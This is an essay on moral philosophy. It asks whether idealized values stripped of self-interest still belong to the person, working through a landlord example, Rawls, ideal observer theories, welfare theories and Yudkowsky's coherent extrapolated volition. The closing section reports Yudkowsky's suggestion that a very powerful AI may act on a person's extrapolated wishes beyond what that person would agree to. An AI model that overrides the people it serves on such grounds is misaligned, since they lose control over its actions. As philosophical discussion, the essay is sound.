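# Whether Values Purged of Self-Interest Are Still the Person's Own

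## Theories that idealize a person's values, and where they remove self-interest

In moral philosophy, a person's idealized values are what she would value after some specified improvement, such as more information, more reflection or less bias. Philosophers use the idea to explain what is good for a person, what justice requires, and what someone acting on her behalf should do. Some also remove self-interest, by setting aside judgments that benefit her or desires that favour her over others. The remaining values may well be fairer than her original ones, but it is an open question whether they are still hers or those of a generic impartial agent. The answer depends on what counts as self-interest and what makes a value a person's own, both of which can be understood in several ways.

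### Why theorists idealize

The case for idealizing a person's values usually begins with an example of someone who is mistaken about a fact. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this does not help Fred by handing him box A. He asked for that box only because he thought the diamond was in it, so there is a good sense in which he wants box B, though he would deny it at the moment. In its most modest form, idealization means working out what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was.

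People also misjudge what a thing would be like once they had it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. He prefers informed desires to actual ones because the informed person responds to the option as it really is. This is his answer to the philosopher David Enoch, who doubts that anyone who grounds value in desire is entitled to idealize at all. Enoch argues that it makes sense to clean a watch because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading settled what time it was, cleaning it would be pointless. By the same reasoning, he sees no point in improving a woman's desires if they settle what is good for her. Sobel compares idealizing desires to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers have her cleanse her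 palate between flavours so that she tastes each one properly, and they can do this without having in mind an answer she ought to reach.

That seems a fair defence of giving people information. It does not obviously justify taking away their self-interest, because a person can know exactly what comfort and money are like and still want them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that idealization appeals to people partly because they confuse it with correcting instrumental mistakes, which are mistakes about how to get what one already wants. Fred's mistake is of that kind. Harriet, another of Carlsmith's characters, feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and wishes she did not. Learning about a hidden box would not correct her desire. A theorist who wants to remove it, or anybody's self-interest, needs some further reason.

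### Anna and Ben

Take a cellist called Anna, who lets a flat to a tenant called Ben. Five of her attitudes matter here.

- She thinks rent control unjust, and she would lose by it. This is a self-favouring judgment: a moral judgment from which the person who makes it stands to gain.
- She wants comfort and a good income. She makes no moral claim in wanting them.
- She wants to be the one who records a neglected composer. This is a personal project, an aim that gives a life direction and whose content may include that this person achieves it. If another cellist made the recording first, and made it beautifully, the composer would have his due and Anna would still have lost something she wanted.
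- She puts her daughter before strangers. Philosophers call greater care for particular people partial concern.
- She wants to outrank a colleague and wishes she did not. Her wish is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have.

All five could loosely be called self-interest, but only the view of rent control is a claim about justice, and the rivalry is the only one Anna wishes she didn't have.

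### Four theories and the point at which self-interest goes

John Rawls built his account of justice on a method that starts from judgments people already make. A person looks for principles that fit her moral judgments, then revises the judgments where a principle persuades her and the principles where it does not, until the two agree. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, calls this end state reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow kind from a wide kind. In the narrow kind, the person only smooths out irregularities in her existing views. In the wide kind, she ideally weighs every plausible principle and every relevant argument, and her sense of justice may change radically. Rawls cares about the wide kind, though he doubts that anyone can fully reach it.

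Rawls removes self-interest at the start of this process by admitting only considered judgments, those that people make "under conditions favorable to the exercise of the sense of justice". He leaves aside judgments people make when they are upset or frightened. He also excludes those made when "we stand to gain one way or the other", because he expects too much attention to one's own interests to distort the verdict. His earlier *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) states this last exclusion a little more narrowly, requiring that the judge not stand to gain "in any immediate and personal way".

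Rawls's rule therefore excludes Anna's opinion of rent control, at least while she has a flat to let. The rule limits the circumstances in which she judges, not what she may conclude, so Rawls would admit the same opinion from a violinist who owns nothing and rents nothing. The rule also doesn't apply to Anna's wish for comfort or her plan to record the composer, because Rawls is describing a sense of justice and leaves out most of what a person cares about.

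Ideal observer theories remove self-interest even earlier, in the definition of the judge. An ideal observer is an imagined judge, fully informed and impartial, whose reactions settle what is right. The idea has precursors in David Hume and Adam Smith, and the American philosopher Roderick Firth gave it its best-known modern form in 1952. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, can picture all of them vividly, has no stake in the case and no passions about it, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. This observer is not Anna and has no daughter to put first, though it may approve of parents who put their own children first, as a practice open to all parents. Firth's theory therefore implies nothing about Anna's values unless someone adds that the observer's reactions are the ones Anna would have at her best.

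Peter Railton's version starts from a particular person and consults an ideal adviser, an improved version of that person who is asked what he or she would want for the actual one. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) takes an ordinary individual A and imagines A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's constitution, circumstances and history, and no defect in fitting means to ends. Railton asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's actual position. The question is about A's position because A+ may have quite different needs. For instance, A may badly need information that A+ already has.

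Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. This procedure does not remove self-interest, because Railton is looking for what is good for Lonnie. He also accepts that some people may be made in such a way that their good includes things others find repulsive. If anything, theorists of well-being tend to set aside desires that are unrelated to the person's own good. Sobel points out that, following John Stuart Mill, they have allowed that a person can have such desires even when informed, which leaves room for self-sacrifice.

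Railton introduces impartiality when he turns from a person's good to moral rightness. There he asks what would be rational if everybody's interests counted equally and everybody were fully informed. Anna's interest in her income still counts as hers, but it gets no more weight than Ben's interest in his. Railton sees no guarantee that the answer will match what is rational from Anna's own point of view, and he allows that a rational person may have no reason to obey a moral demand. His account of Anna's good therefore leaves her self-interest intact, and he does not treat the impartial standard as one of her values.

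The last of the four theories, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would agree in wanting "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The third condition may remove self-interest, but it doesn't mention it, so whether any is removed depends on what the person wishes, or would wish, to be without. Anna's rivalry with her colleague is an obvious candidate, but her preference for her daughter is not, unless a better-informed Anna would wish that away too.

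These theories remove an attitude either because the person wishes, or would wish, to be without it, or because of an outside rule, by which the theorist or designer excludes attitudes of that kind whatever the person wishes. Rawls's bar on judgments in which the person has a stake is an outside rule, so it applies to Anna's whether or not she would like to keep them. Carlsmith lists both kinds of removal among the usual forms of idealization, which include eliminating "biases" and eliminating attitudes a person does not endorse or want.

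### The dilemma

Loeb (1995) traces the attraction of full-information theories to the intuitions that a person's good must have some link to what moves her, and that her motives are better when she is fully informed. These intuitions agree in Fred's case, since he still wants the diamond once he knows about box B. They can conflict when a theorist starts removing self-interest, and the theorist then faces a problem whichever intuition takes priority.

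Suppose the theorist removes self-interest only shallowly, by giving Anna the facts and correcting her reasoning but leaving her concerns as they were. She now knows what rent control would do to Ben, other tenants and the supply of flats, but she still has a flat to let, so her stake can continue to bias how she weighs these facts. Knowing her own mind may help somewhat. Carlsmith describes a woman, Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she learned that it came from a desire to impress a friend and fit in. A fully informed Anna would likewise know how far the rent had influenced her view of justice. But Betty would give up the feeling because its origin bothers her. If the origin of Anna's view does not bother her, or bothers her less than losing the income would, her judgment will be as biased after idealization as before. It will also have gained some authority,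 because people can now cite it as what Anna would think if she knew everything.

Suppose instead that the removal is deep, and the theorist takes out every attitude that gives special weight to Anna, or to anyone because of a relation to Anna. Her plan for the recording is reduced to a wish that somebody record the composer well, and her love for her daughter to a wish that children flourish, with her own child counting no more than any other. Her comfort matters exactly as much as Ben's. These values may be admirable, but the same procedure may leave Ben with much the same list, and it is then hard to say what makes Anna's list her own. The same problem arises if the improved Fred no longer cares about having a diamond and would give it to whoever needs it most. A helper who sends the diamond to a stranger may be doing the right thing, but it is much less clear that she is helping Fred,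 which was the whole point of looking past his request for box A.

Giving a person vastly more information can create a similar problem, even without removing self-interest. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe cannot explain to the original Joe what is good about this world. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has simply become an alien, and he is unsure whether the question has an answer. The actual Anna, by contrast, can understand the purified Anna, since she knows what it would mean to care about all children equally. But she may not want to become that person, and the purified values may not seem like her own.

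The dilemma applies to a theorist who needs the impartial verdict to be free of bias, so that others can trust it, and also to be Anna's own, so that it has a claim on her. It does not apply to Firth or Railton, because neither offers the verdict as a report of what Anna values. Even a theorist who faces the dilemma need not remove self-interest to the same depth from all five attitudes. One could drop the judgment about rent control and the wish to outrank the colleague, and leave the attitudes about the daughter and the recording unchanged. But the theorist would need a reason to draw the line there, and the examples of Fred's box and Lonnie's milk do not provide one.

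### Four senses of "her own"

The deep side of the dilemma depends on the charge that Anna's purified values are no longer her own. This charge can mean at least four things.

- A value may be her own because it belongs to her real self, to what she is at bottom, whatever she currently thinks or wants. A philosopher who holds that the impartial Anna is the true one relies on this sense, and Anna's protests do not refute him.
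- It may be her own because it is open to her recognition: Anna as she is, perhaps after some explanation, can see the point of it and begin to care. Yudkowsky has a rough measure for this, which he calls distance. It runs from a volition that a person would readily agree with on hearing it explained to one that she would find blankly incomprehensible. A person who cannot recognize or care about the values that others ascribe to her is in a condition of alienation.
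- It may be her own because she is its author or endorser. She formed it, or she stands behind it by standards she accepts. Philosophers discuss this under the name of authenticity.
- It may be her own because it is individual to her, and marks her off from Ben and from everyone else who goes through the same procedure.

In ordinary cases, a value can be a person's own in one of these senses but not in another. Anna's desire to outrank one particular colleague is highly individual, but she disowns it. She fully endorses her conviction that cruelty is wrong, but shares it with nearly everybody. A hypnotist might leave her with a warm concern for strangers that she recognizes and feels but had no part in forming. And someone might ascribe to her real self an impartial love of children that the actual Anna, who has a child of her own, cannot bring herself to share. If a deep purification leaves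 Anna and Ben with identical lists of values, those values are no longer individual to either of them. We need separate arguments to determine whether Anna could recognize them, endorse them, or find her real self in them.

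## What counts as self-interest, and when removing it only corrects a bias

Whether Anna's purified values are still hers depends partly on which of her five attitudes the theorist has removed. Her opinion of rent control is a judgment, which her stake in it may have biased. The other four are desires for her own good, for an achievement that has to be hers, for her daughter's good before a stranger's, and for rank. A reason for removing one may not be a reason for removing another, and philosophers have often meant only one or two of them by "self-interest".

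### Self-love and the particular passions

In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), the English clergyman and philosopher Joseph Butler distinguished self-love, a person's general desire for her own happiness, from the particular passions, which are desires for particular things. Hunger is a desire for food, ambition for honour, and compassion for the relief of somebody who suffers. Butler argued that self-love could achieve nothing without these passions, because happiness consists in enjoying things a person already has some liking for, and someone who wanted only to be happy would have no way of becoming so.

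Anna's wish for comfort and income is the only one of her attitudes that comes close to self-love in this sense, and even that wish includes a liking for particular things, such as a warm room to practise in. Her rivalry with her colleague is a particular passion, and it may well work against her self-love. Butler observed that people knowingly ruin themselves out of passion, and Anna could lose her sleep and most of her friends trying to finish above one other cellist. Even if she cared only about her own happiness, she might want to be rid of the rivalry. Removing it would then make her more prudent but no more impartial.

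Butler also objected to the still popular argument that every desire is selfish because it belongs to the person who has it and its satisfaction pleases her. He replied that love of one's neighbour is as truly one's own affection as self-love is. Every desire has an owner, but its object determines whether it is self-interested. Anna could therefore, in principle, lose all her self-love and still have values of her own. It also follows that a theorist cannot get rid of self-interest by removing whatever is distinctively Anna's, since much of that has nothing to do with her advantage.

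### Why Firth's observer has no daughter

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth describes an ideal observer who is disinterested, with no stake in the cases he judges. Firth defines a disinterested observer as one who has no particular interests. A person has a particular interest in something if he desires it because he believes it has a certain property, and that property cannot be defined without a proper name or a word such as "I", "here", "now" or "this".

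The definition removes greed. Anna wants the rent because it would come to her, and nobody can state that reason without a name or the word "I". But the same is true of her reason for wanting one particular girl to flourish, which is that the girl is her daughter, so the definition also removes her love of her child. It removes her wish to be the one who records the composer too. It would even remove a wish that somebody should record him, if she wants this because the music is his, though few people would call devotion to a dead composer selfish. At most, a wish that neglected music of a certain quality should find listeners could survive.

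None of this is a mistake on Firth's part. He was describing a judge, and it is reasonable to want a judge who does not love one of the parties. The observer can still approve of parents who put their own children first, because that principle contains no proper name. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, credits the philosopher Cynthia Stark with showing that such theories leave room for partial concern. The trouble starts only if a theorist takes the observer's disinterestedness as a pattern for improving Anna herself. She would then approve of mothers who put their daughters first and have no inclination to put her own daughter first. (Whether observers without particular interests would all agree with one another is a separate matter.)

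### Theories of welfare that keep only the self-regarding desires

Theorists of well-being tend to do the reverse, setting aside desires unrelated to the person's own good. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) give the example of the preferences that lead people to donate to charity, though they add that exactly where to draw the line is a somewhat subtle matter.

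The philosopher Mark Overvold gave the best-known reason for this restriction in 1980. Suppose that what is best for a person is whatever she would most want if she were fully informed, and that people who act voluntarily do what they most want to do. Then anyone who acts voluntarily and with full information does what is best for herself, and self-sacrifice is impossible by definition. Overvold's example, which *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) discusses at length, is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons get their education and lead happy lives. The father has plainly given up his own good for theirs, but the theory implies that he did what was best for himself, because he knew the facts and preferred this outcome.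 Overvold's solution was to count towards a person's welfare only desires that, roughly, involve that person.

Overvold and Firth therefore classify love of one's child differently. Firth counts it as a particular interest, like greed, while Overvold holds that the father's desire for his sons' success lies outside his own interest, which is why his death is a sacrifice. The example suggests that concern for particular people is poorly described as self-interest, because it can move people to give up everything else they have. Yet a theorist who modelled Anna on Firth's observer would remove this concern as well.

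Heathwood thinks that Overvold's restriction is a mistake and that a desire theory can allow for self-sacrifice without it. On the theory that Overvold criticizes, what is best for the father depends on which whole life he now prefers. Heathwood instead compares how far each possible life would satisfy the desires that the father would have during it. If he lives, his sons do somewhat less well and he feels guilty from time to time, but he gets over it and has decades to form and satisfy new desires. That life can contain far more satisfaction than the short one, so it can be better for him even though he prefers the short one. Heathwood also imagines a good Samaritan to whom an evil genius offers two lives. In one she lives in decadence and enjoys it, while everybody else is miserable. In the other she toils against her wishes and everybody else flourishes, though she no longer even wants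 them to. She chooses the second, knowing that the first would satisfy far more of her desires, so even a person who knows all the facts can prefer a life that is worse for her.

Heathwood then considers a harder case, in which Alice makes what looks like a small sacrifice by giving up a night at the disco to help at a soup kitchen. He argues that if she would have spent the whole evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is no longer obvious that she has given up anything. A person can act for the sake of others and also benefit from doing so.

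On Heathwood's account, a person benefits when her desires about other people are satisfied. If someone badly wants a team to win and it does, he thinks, things have gone well for that person in at least this respect. By the same reasoning, Anna's life goes better when her daughter flourishes, because Anna wants her to. If this is right, a theorist who wanted to remove every desire whose satisfaction benefits Anna would have to remove practically all of them. The theorist would do better to remove only her desire for her own good as such, which Butler calls self-love.

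The table compares these three ways of drawing the line with Rawls's bar on judgments in which the person has a stake.

| Anna's attitude | Is it self-love in Butler's sense? | Does Rawls's rule exclude it? | Could Firth's observer have it? | Does it bear on her own good, on Overvold's restriction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks rent control unjust | No, it is a judgment | Yes, while she has a flat to let | Yes, but not because of the rent | It is not a desire |
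| Wants comfort and income | Largely | No | No | Yes |
| Wants to record the composer herself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Puts her daughter first | No | No | No | Mostly not |
| Wants to outrank a colleague | No | No | No | Yes |

No two columns agree, so a proposal to remove self-interest is incomplete until its author has said which line he is using.

### Correcting a judgment by the person's own standard

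Anna's judgment about rent control is the most promising case for removing self-interest without removing anything of her own. When she calls rent control unjust, she means something that would be just as true if Ben owned the flat and she were the tenant, not that it would lose her money. She would be embarrassed to defend the judgment by pointing to her bank balance. She is therefore applying a standard of justice that she accepts, but her stake can distort how she applies it. For instance, she may dwell on landlords who could no longer afford repairs and pass quickly over tenants who had to leave when the rent went up. If this happens, she fails at something she was trying to do, and anyone who corrects the distortion helps her do it, much as Fred's friend helps him by opening box B.

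Rawls's reasons for his exclusion fit this argument well. He wanted to begin with judgments that show a person's moral capacities without distortion. Two of his conditions are that the person is calm and has no stake in the matter. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt 2022) lists two more, that she wants to reach a correct judgment and is fairly confident of the one she reaches. Rawls later compared these conditions with the position of judges, umpires and referees. When a judge steps down from a case in which she owns shares, nobody thinks she has given up part of her character, and she may do it because she cares about deciding cases well. Rawls used the conditions only to keep out judgments with an obvious source of error, and he did not claim that a judgment that meets them must be true.

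People seem to treat a personal stake as a source of error in their own moral opinions. The philosopher Richard Brandt, whom Kawall quotes, thought one merit of ideal observer theories was that they explain why we reject our earlier moral opinions when we think they reflect self-interest. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* attributes a related claim to Adam Smith, that people want to be worthy of praise as well as to receive it. Someone who wanted only to receive it would have no reason to mind if her reasoning was distorted, as long as the people around her approved.

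Experiments can test whether a stake distorts judgment. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students the papers of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist who had collided with a car was suing its driver for $100,000. The students worked in pairs, with one randomly assigned to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student privately estimated a fair settlement and the judge's award, and earned a small bonus if the estimate of the award was close. The pairs then tried to settle, and those who failed had to accept the judge's award and pay legal costs. Half of the pairs learned their sides before reading the papers, and the other half only afterwards.

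When students knew their side before reading the papers, the plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $18,500 more than the defendants expected, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and only 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, so the difference must come from what happened while they were reading. Posturing is also unlikely to explain it, because students who misreported their private guesses about the judge risked losing the bonus.

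These results support the claim that a stake can change how somebody weighs evidence even when she is trying to be accurate. But the students considered only one lawsuit, and they played their part briefly and for small sums. Anna has been a landlord for years and has much more money at risk, which may make her bias worse, though we cannot infer from the experiment by how much. Nor can we infer that her view of rent control is false, since somebody with a stake may still be right.

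A weakness of this argument is that Anna's stake may have shaped her standard as well as how she applies it. Suppose years of letting flats have taught her to believe that owners may do as they like with their property, and she now applies this principle consistently. Then she makes no mistake in applying it that a critic could correct. The critic could still appeal to a more general standard of hers, such as that a fair rule is one she could defend to Ben without mentioning that the flat is hers. But the more general the standard he has to appeal to, and the more of her other principles he has to overturn, the less plausible it is that he is only helping her apply her own view.

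### Why the argument does not extend to desires

The argument for correction applies to Anna's judgment about rent control because she is trying to say something true about justice, and her own stake can bias that judgment. Her wish for a comfortable chair makes no claim about justice, or that her comfort matters more than Ben's, so it contains no error for impartial reflection to correct. The same is true of her plan to record the composer, where her stake in the recording is part of what she wants. Rawls's reasons for excluding judgments in which a person has a stake therefore do not obviously justify a similar rule for desires.

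Partial concern can bias a judgment. If Anna sits on the jury of a youth competition in which her daughter plays, she will probably judge the performance too kindly. The usual remedy is for her to leave the jury, not to love her daughter less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality has a similar example, a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She puts her own children before other people's but treats the five alike, and she can also be impartial between the job candidates. The entry points out that these are different practices, since merit matters in choosing a candidate but has no place in caring for one's children.

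Anna's rivalry is similar. It may lead her to underrate her colleague's playing, and she can correct that opinion by listening to a recording without knowing who is playing. She may still want to outrank the colleague afterward. If a theorist then removes that desire, he cannot justify this as correcting a mistake about music. He would need another justification, such as her wish to be rid of the desire.

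### People who protest on their own behalf

Rawls's rule also applies to people whose stake is that they are the victims. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised this objection in 2010, and *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests* (Edward 2022) quotes it in full. Kelly and McGrath's example is the judgment that a person of colour should not receive less consideration because of being a person of colour. A person of colour has a strong interest in this being true, so Rawls's rule seems to require her to set the judgment aside when she works out her view of justice, which is absurd. She normally has excellent reasons for believing it, and Kelly and McGrath think it would be a mistake for her to ignore it.

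Ben is in a milder version of this position. He thinks it unjust that Anna can raise his rent by a third when he has nowhere else to go, and he stands to gain if people agree with him. The rule excludes both his judgment and Anna's, and leaves the matter to people who neither own nor rent. They are free of this bias, but they may know little about what it is like to look for a flat at short notice. On subjects such as taxation, almost everybody stands to gain or lose, so applying the rule strictly would leave hardly anyone to consult.

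Edward suggests, on Rawls's behalf, that the person of colour should start from similar judgments in which she has less of a stake. For example, it was wrong of the university to fire Sally for her height, David for his weight and John-Peter for his tattoo, since none of these affected their work. Any general principle that accounts for these judgments will also forbid discrimination by skin colour, so she loses nothing by leaving her own case out. This may work where the comparison is already familiar. But a principle about height and tattoos can't help until somebody notices that an injury belongs with these others, and the victims are often the first to notice. Edward also mentions the worry that some groups have suffered so much prejudice that they need explicit rules against discrimination, and he thinks Rawls's philosophy is poorly suited to that kind of historical sensitivity.

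Rechnitzer and Schmidt consider a more generous reading of Rawls, in which a person asks herself whether she would accept the judgment if it did not affect her, and drops it only if she holds it solely because of her own interests. The woman in Kelly and McGrath's example would easily pass this test, and Ben might too. Rechnitzer and Schmidt still doubt that she should have to take a test before her judgment counts. They ask whether the immediate thought "I am being treated unfairly here" should not have a place in moral reflection. Nobody can tell in advance whether such a thought rests on self-interest alone, because finding that out is part of the inquiry.

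Rawls's other conditions raise the same problem. Rechnitzer and Schmidt point out that anger can draw attention to an injustice that has no name yet, and that someone who insisted on being calm first might overlook it. They quote the philosopher Sem de Maagt on people who doubted that homosexuality was wrong when nearly everyone called it a sin. Such people probably held their opinion hesitantly, so a rule that excludes hesitant judgments would have excluded theirs.

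### What a bias is if there is no independent moral truth

So far the argument has treated a biased judgment as a kind of error. This makes sense if there are moral truths independent of what anybody thinks, since a bias is then whatever leads people away from them. But many philosophers who idealize values do not believe in such truths, and a version of Enoch's point about the watch applies to them. If people's judgments settle what is just, it is unclear what a theorist would be correcting by removing some of the influences on those judgments.

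Babcock's experiment suggests part of an answer, because it reveals a bias without relying on any view about the right damages. Participants became plaintiffs or defendants at random, so nothing in the motorcyclist's case could explain why the two groups read it differently. Anna can try a similar test by imagining that Ben owns the flat and she is the tenant. If her opinion of rent control reverses, she has been responding to her own position, which she herself says has no bearing on justice. Her opinion then fails a standard she accepts, so we can call it biased without assuming any further moral truth.

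The same exchange does not show that her love for her daughter is biased. If another girl had been her child, she would have loved that girl instead. She can admit this without embarrassment, because she never thought her devotion was a response to some merit in her daughter that every stranger ought to recognize.

Imagining an exchange of places doesn't help when a whole society shares the same stake. Slaveholders who imagine changing places with one another will find no bias in their views about slaves. Ben-Moshe tries to solve this problem by using Smith's ideas to build a more demanding standard from ordinary social life. People judge each other and learn to see themselves as others see them, but they discover that actual spectators are often misinformed or have a stake of their own. Since they want to deserve approval, they come to imagine a spectator who is well informed and has no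 connection with either side. This imagined spectator may at first share their society's prejudices and consider only the people whom that society counts. Ben-Moshe argues that the spectator's view becomes universal when people stop restricting its concern arbitrarily and include everyone an action affects.

Ben-Moshe's account is meant for people who do without independent moral truths, and it gives them a fairly clear sense in which a stake distorts judgment. He does not claim to have refuted those who believe in such truths. His account is also less demanding of Anna than Firth's definition. Smith's spectator sees her as "but one of the multitude", so she learns that the rent matters no more than a similar sum would matter to Ben, but she can go on wanting it. However, someone in a slaveholding society could reasonably doubt whether the universal spectator represents values he already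 had. That depends on whether he would himself regard the restriction to fellow slaveholders as arbitrary once he had thought about it.

### Leaving the judgment in

Rechnitzer and Schmidt conclude that moral philosophy should abandon Rawls's filter. They admit that excluding obvious sources of error saves time and makes the remaining judgments more credible. They also acknowledge the argument that a judgment made from self-interest is not really a moral judgment, because morality is impartial by nature. But they think the search for reflective equilibrium can do everything the filter was meant to do, with less risk of throwing away something valuable.

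On Rechnitzer and Schmidt's proposal, Anna weighs her opinion of rent control alongside everything else she believes, including the fact that she has a flat to let, which is a reason to trust the opinion less. If the opinion conflicts with her other convictions and has little to support it apart from her interest, she will give it up. If good arguments support it, she can keep it, and she will know why. Ben's complaint goes through the same process. Several judgments that look weak individually may together outweigh one that looked strong, which could never happen if the theorist had discarded the weak ones at the start. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would reserve the term "considered judgment" for the judgments that remain at the end.

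They add that a filter would itself need justification, and that we can only justify it by weighing the arguments for it in an inquiry that does not yet use it. So the filter cannot be an essential part of the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium, Joseph Raz made a related point about Rawls's exclusion of hesitant judgments, which is that if the aim is to describe our moral capacity, leaving out some of the judgments it produces may be self-defeating.

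This proposal affects whether the resulting values are Anna's own. Rawls's filter is an outside rule, whereas under this proposal she drops the judgment herself, for reasons she has weighed against her other commitments. So she would find it hard to complain that somebody had replaced her view of justice with a stranger's.

Her stake may distort the weighing too. In Babcock's experiment, the bias came in as the students read the evidence, and someone who reflects on her opinion has only the evidence as she has read it. Kelly and McGrath argue more generally that adjusting beliefs to fit each other does not reliably remove a bad one. Their example is a person who starts from the judgment that one is morally required to kill at random from time to time. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that wide reflective equilibrium demands much more than consistency. The person must also answer the arguments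 against her view and consider the theories of people she regards as her equals or as experts, and hardly anyone could do this and still believe in random killing.

That reply is convincing about random killing, because arguments against it are easy to find. It is less convincing about rent control, because able people disagree about it and Anna can easily find some who share her opinion. Reflection is more likely to correct her if Ben takes part. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman, whom Kawall also quotes, holds that people can't be trusted to detect their own biases by thinking by themselves, and that the main remedy is to talk to others, who often see those biases plainly. Ben has a stake too, but his interest is opposed to Anna's, and he is unlikely to let her pass quickly over the tenants.

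Even this may not be enough, because Anna could listen to Ben, answer him fairly, and still think rent control unjust, partly because of the rent. Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept this consequence. They hold that if a person's judgment survives in an adequately wide equilibrium, it is reasonable for that person to accept it, and that other people remain free to reach a different equilibrium and act on it. Anna's view is then clearly her own, but a theorist who needs a verdict that Ben can trust may still want to exclude it.

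## The wish to be a better person in coherent extrapolated volition

Anna wishes she did not want to outrank her colleague. Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition to take such wishes into account through its third condition, that people "were more the people we wished we were". The first two conditions, more knowledge and faster thinking, may change what a person wants, but only through what she learns and works out. The third can change her concerns directly, based on her wish to be a different sort of person.

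### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky explains this condition with two stories about Fred, the man who wanted the diamond. In one, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder a man named Steve, but he consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky does not think that killing Steve on Fred's behalf would help Fred, and he adds that he would not kill Steve in any case. This story is the simpler of the two because Fred already rejects the desire.

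In the harder story, Fred has decided to murder Steve, and when questioned he says that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. A helper who relied on Fred's words would have to accept this as his considered view. Yudkowsky instead supposes that the helper can look inside Fred's mind and predict how it would develop, and that the helper discovers four things by doing so.

1. Fred believes, or at least says, that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He also hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, an idea he gets from the beliefs of his native islands.
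2. This hope would grow deeper and stronger over the years, even after Fred had learned that celestial beings are a myth.
3. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him. His talk of protecting other people is a rationalization.
4. If Fred's hatred were weaker, he would repudiate the decision and be horrified at his earlier self.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

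The third discovery resembles the correction of Anna's judgment about rent control. Fred's decision rests on a motive that he himself rules out, so he may give up the decision once he recognizes the motive. But he could still hate Steve. The reason for weakening the hatred itself is Fred's hope of becoming someone who hates nobody. He first formed this hope as part of a myth, but the second discovery shows that he would keep it without the myth.

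Fred's horror at his earlier self proves little by itself, though it seems to be the most striking evidence. If the helper had weakened Fred's conscience instead of his hatred, Fred would be comfortable with killing Steve and perhaps embarrassed that he had ever hesitated. Carlsmith points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could easily come to regard the brainwashing as an improvement. The helper therefore needs a reason to weaken the hatred rather than the conscience, and Fred provides one by wishing to be rid of his hatred but not his conscience. The hatred is then removed by his own wish. Yudkowsky chose the rule that such wishes should count, but what it removes depends on what Fred wishes.

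### How far the better Fred is from Fred

Yudkowsky calls this a medium-distance volition. Fred would accept a nearer one as soon as he heard it explained, as he would about box B, and he could not understand the most distant ones at all. For a medium-distance volition, he would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. Distance also depends on how firm the steps leading to the volition were.

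Fred probably would not immediately agree that he wants to spare Steve, because he believes his own story about protecting people. He would have to recognize his hatred and perhaps find out what it is like to be without it. But he could still reach that conclusion, since it depends on a belief and a hope he already has. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would treat Fred's later regret like his disappointment on opening an empty box, and would call the distance short. So distance depends partly on how much the person's values would change and partly on how familiar people are with that kind of change.

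Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helper should not go beyond what the person being helped would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too inclined to interfere with them for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper cannot claim to overrule him on his behalf, though a friend could still stop him for Steve's sake. Yudkowsky allows a very powerful AI to go further. He imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it once Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing and obey. Yudkowsky does not think giving Fred such a genie would help him.

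Yudkowsky also suggests that distant volitions should count for less, and that as distance grows they should weaken faster as reasons to act than as reasons to refrain. Suppose our remote future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He warns that extrapolating a person's wish to be a better person can add a lot of distance. By this rule, a remote and very impartial Anna might have enough authority to veto a plan to sabotage her colleague, but much less authority to spend the daughter's school fees on strangers. However, in a note he added to the essay, Yudkowsky demotes these rules about influence to something the AI might adopt later.

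### "Human" and "humane"

Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we, as humans, wish we were. He wants the extrapolation to capture both. His definition of "humane" mentions neither kindness, which the word ordinarily suggests, nor impartiality, so its content depends on what people wish. He lists compassion and fairness among the things he values in humanity, but also self-reliance, sexuality, naughtiness and "juvenile mischief", and an impartial judge would have little reason to value the last two.

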